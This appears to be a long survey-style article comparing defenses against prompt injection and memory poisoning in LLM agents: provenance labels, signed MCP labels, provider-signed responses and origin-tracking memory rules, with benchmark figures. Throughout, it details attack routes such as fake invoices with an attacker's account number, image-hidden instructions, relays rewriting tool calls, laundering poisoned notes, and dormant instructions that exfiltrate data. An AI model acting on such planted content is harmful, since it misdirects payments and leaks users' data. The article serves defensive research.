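| Defense | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
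| Agent-Sentry with simple rules, tested on the runs it learned from | 94.3% | 95.1% | 5.46 |
| Agent-Sentry with simple rules, tested on new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.46 |
| Agent-Sentry with a trained classifier, tested on new runs | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.30 |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.26 |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.60 |

The first row gives the paper's headline figures for these tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal consider that setting fair because developers write policies for Progent and CaMeL with similar knowledge of the environment. The rows for new runs better show how Agent-Sentry would handle requests it hasn't seen. The trained classifier did badly on new runs because it had only 126 legitimate runs and a small part of the larger benchmark to learn from.

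Agent-Sentry would probably let the stranger's invoice through. The account number is new and comes from an email, so the first two checks would most likely leave the decision to the language model. That model looks for passages that don't belong in the source, such as a command in the middle of a bill. An account number belongs on an invoice, and the owner did ask the agent to pay. Sequeira and Iqbal admit that their method won't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number.

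They also rely on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from. The software checks some of these reports, for example by looking for the value in the text the model named, but it still depends on the model. CaMeL's interpreter instead keeps its own records, so a misled model can't change them.

### When one label covers too much

All of these systems need correct initial labels. For genuine artifacts, whether a label is correct depends heavily on how much data it covers. Agent-Sentry labels whole tools as trusted or untrusted. In its email agent example, the tools that fetch contacts and drafts are trusted, and the tool that reads email is untrusted. But a draft reply usually quotes the message it answers, so the trusted drafts tool can return a stranger's words.

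FIDES allows a separate label for each field, which better suits a mixed message like the library's notice. In the tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Developers of a real mail service would have no such list of attacks, so they would have to decide for themselves how to label each field.

Kolluri and colleagues divided web pages in a similar way. On simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, they marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted. PRUDENTIA stopped every attack in 84 test cases and never needed approval. The tasks were easy for this design because the agent can upvote or comment on a post without reading it. The sites also keep users' text separate from their own controls, whereas an email often combines the template and a stranger's words in one body.

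The sender could mark its own words in a form that mail tools can read, much as Sentry could separate its guidance from the text of a report. Until senders do this, the integrity labels that Costa and colleagues describe, which list everyone who could have written a value, might help a little. The body of Maria's notice would have the label "library, any member". The agent could tell from this label that the library wasn't the only author, but not who wrote which words.

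### Signed labels in MCP

A label can also get lost or changed as it passes between agents. In October 2026, *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues) proposed signing the label. The paper addresses instructions hidden in images, such as a logo in an email signature. Filters that scan text can't detect the instruction until a tool decodes the image, and other agents may then mistake the decoded text for ordinary output from another agent.

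In this design, the MCP software marks the text as untrusted as soon as a decoding tool returns it. Using a key that no agent has, the software signs a record of the text, the tool, the label and the earlier results the text depends on. The signature proves that this software gave this label to this exact text and that nobody has changed either since. It doesn't show who wrote the text or whether the text is true.

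The signature also doesn't prove that an agent is presenting the right label. A compromised agent could submit a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated result. The MCP software therefore keeps its own ledger of the untrusted content that has reached each agent. Before a sensitive action, it checks the ledger and blocks the action if the agent has received untrusted content, even if the agent presents a valid label from another result.

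The test used only 24 hidden instructions and one small model. All 24 worked against the undefended agents, 15 got past each of two text filters, and none got past the signed labels. Unsigned labels also stopped all 24 as long as the data stayed within one trusted system. The signature helped only when a compromised agent passed a forged label to a separate system that couldn't consult the ledger.

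One of three legitimate tasks failed at first because it used an invoice number that a tool had read from a scan. The agent completed the task after a logged approval step marked the number as trusted. An attacker can't trigger the approval, but may have written the number that someone else approves.

Labels here apply to a tool's whole result, and Yocam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't mark only part of a decoded output as trusted. By default, a tool's output counts as trusted unless the tool is on the list of decoders or used untrusted input. An ordinary mail search would therefore have to be on the list too, or the library's notice would be marked as trusted.

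### Provider-signed responses

A proposal from May 2026 protects the model's reply on its way back to the agent. Many users connect their agents to a model through a relay, a service that forwards requests to the provider. They often do this to save money or get around regional restrictions. The relay can read and change everything that passes through it. Luo and colleagues cite a study of 428 such services in which nine inserted code into responses.

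One proposal is for the provider to sign the parts of a response that determine what the agent does, namely the tools it calls, their arguments and the reason the model stopped. The signature also covers the conversation, the turn and a fingerprint of the request. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent acts and rejects any response without a valid one. Unlike a DKIM signature on an email, this signature is valid for only one turn of one conversation, so a relay between the provider and the agent can't reuse an old response.

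In tests on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, a relay that rewrote responses achieved its goal 74.6% of the time against an undefended agent and 50.1% against CaMeL. When responses were signed, the relay never succeeded, and no legitimate responses were rejected. CaMeL was less effective than signatures, as expected, because its interpreter trusts the plan it receives and the relay can change that plan. Providers didn't sign responses at the time, so Luo and colleagues put their own signing software in front of the models. The protection depends on providers signing their responses.

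A valid signature would prove that the provider's model produced this tool call in response to this request, but not that the model had understood the request correctly or used reliable data. The table applies the three kinds of signature to the café's invoice.

| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DKIM, on the notice | The invoicing service signed this text, and it hasn't changed since | Who typed the account number |
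| MCP label, on the tool's result | The MCP software marked this text as untrusted, and the label hasn't changed | Whether the account number is the mill's |
| Provider's signature, on the payment call | The model proposed this payment in this conversation | Whether an invoice had misled the model |

All three could be valid for a payment to the stranger. The policy would still have to block the payment, and it could do so only if nobody had already marked his account number as trusted.

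## Agent memory that keeps the origin of each item

Many agents save notes for later sessions. In SafeBreach's tests, Gemini saved a false name from a stranger's message to its long-term memory. A note can also include a supplier's account number but omit that it came from a stranger. CaMeL and FIDES track data within one session, so their labels don't help if the next session starts from an unlabeled note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes storing the origin with the note. Software would check the origin before the agent takes any consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data out.

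### Three ways a note loses its source

The simplest way for an item to lose its origin is through the agent's own summary. Suppose a café owner's agent reads an email saying that the flour mill has changed banks, and saves the note "The mill's account ends in 9026". In a later session, the note looks like a known fact because it doesn't mention the email, and it contains no command for a filter to detect. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a model can't reliably tell where a statement came from once its context contains text from several sources.

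In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, write notes on tasks derived from the AgentDojo benchmark, without telling it to keep track of sources. In 99% of the attack cases, the note presented outside text as the user's history or something similarly authoritative. Only 8.3% of the cases led to an unauthorized action, so a low attack success rate doesn't mean the notes are safe.

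A note can also lose its source when a trusted tool repeats a stranger's text. Suppose the agent passes the email to the café's bookkeeping tool, which extracts the payment details and returns a supplier record with the new account number. The reply is authentic because it comes unaltered from the tool the owner chose, and the tool has done its job correctly. If the agent saves the number with the source "bookkeeping tool", the label is accurate, but it doesn't show that the number came from a stranger's email.

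As with email, signing the reply wouldn't show who wrote its contents. For this reason, *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) rates even audited tools as only "semi-trusted". Signed notes have the same weakness. An agent's summary of a stranger's email was in fact written by the agent, so a signature can't distinguish it from a summary of the owner's instructions.

Stricter record-keeping doesn't solve this either. Louck tested a rule that traces a note back to its source and blocks the action if the trail is unclear. It stopped every attack that relied on the agent's summary, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded because the trail led clearly back to that tool.

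Finally, an attacker can plant several items that seem to agree. If three emails give the same new account number, a system that counts matching notes may treat it as confirmed, even though one person wrote all three. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested A-MemGuard, a defense that compares memories with one another, against five paraphrased copies of a false claim. The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 76.5% to 68.1% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 36.7% to 14.2% with the newer GPT-5.6-terra.

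### Recording the origin at the time of writing

Louck calls all three routes "laundering" and proposes one set of rules against them:

1. When the agent saves an item, software outside the model records the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or outside content. It never works this out from the text.
2. As in FIDES, anything derived from an untrusted item is also untrusted. This covers the agent's summaries and any tool reply if untrusted data went into the call.
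3. An untrusted item can inform an answer, but it can't on its own determine a payee, a setting or a recipient. For that, two independent trusted sources must confirm the value, or the user must freshly authorize that exact action.
4. The software logs its decisions in a chain of hashes, so that anyone checking the log can detect later edits.

Two sources are independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate organizations or trust domains, and don't draw on the same data. A company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not.

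The inherited label stays the same however many times the agent rewrites a note. Ouyang and Hou's system instead estimates how strongly each earlier item influenced a new one, and ignores links below a threshold. In their simulation, the estimate fell by 30% with each further rewrite. A threshold of 0.30 caught a note one step from its source, but catching a note five steps away required a threshold of 0.10 or less.

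### A change of payee

Suppose the café owner's saved payees list the mill's account as ending in 4471. The email about 9026 arrives in March, and the agent saves its note, which the software labels untrusted. In April the owner asks the agent to pay the mill's $640 bill. The agent relies on the note and proposes paying $640 to 9026. Before any money leaves, the software applies the rule:

1. It takes the value that matters for security, here the account number 9026.
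2. It looks for untrusted items that led to this value and finds the March note. If it had found none, it would have allowed the payment.
3. It counts the independent trusted sources that confirm 9026. The saved payees give a different number and the bank has confirmed nothing, so the count is zero.
4. It looks for an unused authorization from the owner for this payment and finds none.
5. It stops the payment and asks the owner.

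| Proposed payment | Support for the account number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $640 to 4471 | The owner's saved payees | Allow |
| $640 to 9026 | A note from one email | Ask the owner |
| $640 to 9026 | Notes from three emails that agree | Ask the owner |
| $640 to 9026 | The email note and the bank's confirmation | Ask the owner |
| $640 to 9026 | The email note, the bank's confirmation and an independent supplier register | Allow |
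| $640 to 9026 | The email note and the owner's fresh approval of this payment | Allow once |

If the mill really has changed banks, the rule only requires one confirmation from the owner. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources would be available for routine actions. A large company may well have them, but a café's agent would probably have to ask the owner.

### Why an old authorization doesn't work again

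The owner's approval is a record of the tool, the account number, the amount, a one-time number and the time. If she approves the payment at 10:02 on April 14, the record covers a $640 payment to account 9026 through the bank's payment tool. The software marks the approval as used when the payment goes out.

In May the mill sends another bill for $640. The tool, account and amount all match the April approval, but that approval's one-time number has already been used, so the owner has to approve again. A DKIM signature, by contrast, stays valid on every copy of an email. The approval also can't cover a payment of $6,400 or a different account, even if someone makes the change between her approval and the payment.

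*PerMIT* (2026), an independent design for agent memory, lets the user approve an exact value for a named tool and reuses that approval. This would save the owner from being asked about 9026 every month, but the approval isn't tied to a particular transaction.

Recording who said something isn't enough to prevent replay. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that checking only the origin of a user's messages would let through an old message presented again, or a conversation with one message missing. The remaining messages would all be genuine even if the missing one was "wait until I've called the mill". The paper's own check requires all of the user's messages from the session, in order.

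A single-use approval doesn't protect an owner who wrongly believes that 9026 belongs to the mill, so the confirmation still has to show her where the number came from. The guarantee that Xu and colleagues give for their own, similar system doesn't cover approvals obtained by deception.

### The three theorems

Louck ranks authority as untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted. D(x) is the level that a defense D gives to an item x, and τ is any series of the three laundering routes. The defense is "malleable" if, for some x and τ,

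D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x)

In other words, rewriting or repeating an item can raise its authority without the consent of anyone entitled to give it. The theorems concern a small model of an agent's memory:

1. A defense that judges a note by its text, or by a record of derivation that rewriting can break, is malleable and will allow some unauthorized action.
2. Without a record of origin made at the time of writing, an unauthorized action is possible.
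3. With that record, and with the rule on independent sources and fresh authorization, no unauthorized action is possible.

A program called TLC checked the theorems by going through every state the model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. For the third theorem, TLC checked 3,270 states.

Real agents store far more than three notes, so Louck extends the third theorem in two parts. TLC started from every state of the small model that satisfies a set of safety conditions, including states the agent could never reach, and confirmed that no single step breaks those conditions. Louck then argues by hand that none of these steps depends on the number of notes or sessions. This argument is short and simple enough to be convincing, but no program has checked a proof for memory of unlimited size.

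The third theorem is also less surprising than it sounds, because the model permits an action only if the security condition holds. The condition therefore holds afterward "by construction", as Louck writes. The theorem confirms that the rule has no loophole in the model, but it can't show that the labels are correct or that real software can tell which note supplied an account number. Louck's main benchmark uses recorded labels. A supporting study matches text instead, and Louck concedes that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value.

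### Results with eight models

Louck compared the rule with stand-ins for three kinds of existing defense on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The table gives percentages averaged over the models.

| Defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate, confirmed actions allowed | Legitimate, unconfirmed actions allowed without asking |
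|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Following the derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The fourth column matters because a defense could also reach 0% by refusing every action. Louck's rule allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. When Louck removed the confirmation route in a related test, no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 77% of ordinary tasks instead of 96%.

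The 68% is weaker evidence against other defenses than it appears, because Louck tested stand-ins rather than the original systems. The stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES assumes that everything in memory is clean, so its 68% is the rate with no defense. This is a fair warning to developers who track data within a session without labeling memory, but it is little evidence of how the two systems perform in their own setting. The stand-in for Ouyang and Hou's system assumes that summarizing breaks the derivation record, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the real system would lose that record. They built the real system to preserve it, and the system stopped every such attack in their own small tests.

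Each figure for a single attack route is based on 192 runs, but those runs may not be very independent. Of the 32 success rates for undefended agents (eight models on four routes), 19 are exactly 67%, which suggests that the choice of scenario decided many of the outcomes.

Other tests support the main result. Louck reproduced four published attacks, including one from *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) that plants a dormant instruction through a single tool call, such as reading an email, and later sends out private data. That attack succeeded 78% of the time against undefended agents, 44% of the time when a model judged the content, and never against Louck's rule. Louck also tested the rule on Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites notes as it stores them. Half the attacks on the undefended version succeeded, and adding the rule stopped them all.

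### When a trusted tool is compromised

All of this depends on the software authenticating each channel and labeling it correctly, which Louck states as an assumption. Access tokens, signed replies, or encrypted connections with certificates on both sides can establish which tool is answering, but not who wrote the text in the answer.

The rule on inherited distrust only partly fills this gap. It marks a tool's reply as untrusted if untrusted data went into the call. But a request for "the mill's latest invoice" contains only the owner's words, and the stranger's account number is already in the invoicing service's database. The reply would count as trusted if the service were on Louck's list of authoritative tools. Services that pass on outsiders' text, such as mail, invoicing and error tracking, therefore have to stay off the list, or each field in their replies needs its own label.

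A compromised tool is a harder problem because it can supply false data under its correct name. Louck tested this with three models by having compromised sources confirm a value that an untrusted item had suggested.

| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% |
| Two that share a provider | 2 | 67% if the software only counts them, 0% if it checks for shared providers |
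| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% |

Louck concludes that requiring two sources limits the damage from one compromised tool. That holds for the cases in the table, but the decision rule requires confirmation only if an untrusted item led to the value. If a trusted tool is compromised and supplies the account number, the software finds no untrusted item and allows the payment at step 2. Louck acknowledges that values from a trusted tool need no confirmation, and names a fully compromised tool as the main remaining risk. For large payments and other actions that are hard to undo, Louck recommends at least three sources and, at the highest risk level, the user's authorization. To close the gap, a developer would have to apply these requirements to trusted values too.

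Wrong source labels are more dangerous than missing ones. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source labels in their system, the system allowed no unauthorized actions, but the share of legitimate actions that succeeded fell to 81.4%. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

### False answers and honest mistakes

Louck's rule doesn't prevent false answers. If Maria's agent saves "Library closed this Friday" as a note, it may repeat this when she asks about opening hours, though it should also tell her where the note came from.

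Li and colleagues ran Louck's software with four models on a benchmark that scores answers. The attack success rate fell to 0.5% to 2.7%, but the agents recalled only 2% to 10% of what users had asked them to remember, compared with 72% to 80% without a defense. In this test the software withheld every note derived from outside content, which is stricter than Louck's design. With a looser setting that restricted only security-relevant values, 39.4% of attacks succeeded.

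Their own system, SAFE-Mem, labels each claim with what it may be used for. An agent could use the note about 9026 to answer "What did the email say about the mill's bank?" but not "Which account should I pay?" SAFE-Mem recalled 83% to 86% of what users had asked to keep and let through 1.5% to 6.2% of attacks, which is a much better balance for an agent that mostly answers questions.

A correct label also doesn't show that a claim is true. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 false statements to an agent's memory, about 1.2% of its contents, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A content filter rejected none of them. Strongly preferring trusted channels raised accuracy to 47.5%. But in a test with no attack, where the evidence for the right answer came through untrusted channels, the same preference cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%. This is a good reason to restrict what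 untrusted notes can do, as Louck does, rather than hide them from the agent.

Notes can also create false authority without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had seven models keep notes on changing permissions. In one case, a manager limits a purchasing permission to lunches. A later database entry, which has no authority to change the permission, also mentions refreshments, and the agent adds them to the permission. When the models updated structured notes step by step, the notes wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests. Agents acted on such false permissions in 99% of trials.

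Labeling the permission as coming from the manager would be correct here but would not fix the error. Filtering permissions by source reduced such errors but also blocked some legitimate actions. Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every three updates worked better, cutting unauthorized actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average without reducing legitimate ones. Rebuilding is possible only if the agent keeps the original messages as well as its notes.

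### Sleeper Channels

A month before Louck's paper, *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposed a similar defense for agents that run all the time, such as OpenClaw. On these agents, a stranger's text can survive as a note, a scheduled job or a changed file and take effect weeks later. In the paper's main scenario, an agent saves a tip from a stranger's email about a daily health check, including a web address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check, and it schedules a job that contacts the stranger's web address. Checking who gave the order reveals nothing wrong, because the owner did give it.

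In their design, each item has tags for the channel, person and device it came from. An item made from others inherits all of their tags:

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

Here τ is the set of tags an item received on arrival, Π is the set it has accumulated, and f is any operation that combines the items b₁ to bₙ, such as a summary. Tags only accumulate, so rewriting can't remove one. The software allows an action with consequences if every tag is trusted or if the owner has approved that exact action. Each approval works only once, as in Louck's design, and has to come from a separate device through a channel the model can't write to. Independent sources can't replace the owner's approval.

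The two designs also differ in which data they check. Louck's rule considers only the items that led to a value such as the account number. Maloyan and Namiot's rule considers everything the model has seen since the session began. It would catch a second payment to the mill's real account triggered by a stranger's notice, while Louck's rule would allow that payment. But after reading one outside email, the agent would have to ask before every consequential action for the rest of the session, and an agent that monitors an inbox reads such emails all day.

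Maloyan and Namiot haven't measured this cost or how many attacks their defense stops. They prove the defense sound under seven assumptions, including that the software detects every time the agent reads or writes data and that nobody can forge an approval. Their 42 software tests check that the code and the OpenClaw source match the paper's description. Only five of the design's ten checkpoints are connected, partly to stand-ins for OpenClaw's own code. In a separate probe without the proposed defense, an unnamed model that had received OpenClaw's standard security warning still scheduled the stranger's job in 19 of 20 trials. Maloyan and Namiot have registered a plan for a full study, with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 harmless tasks to measure how much the checks interfere with ordinary work.
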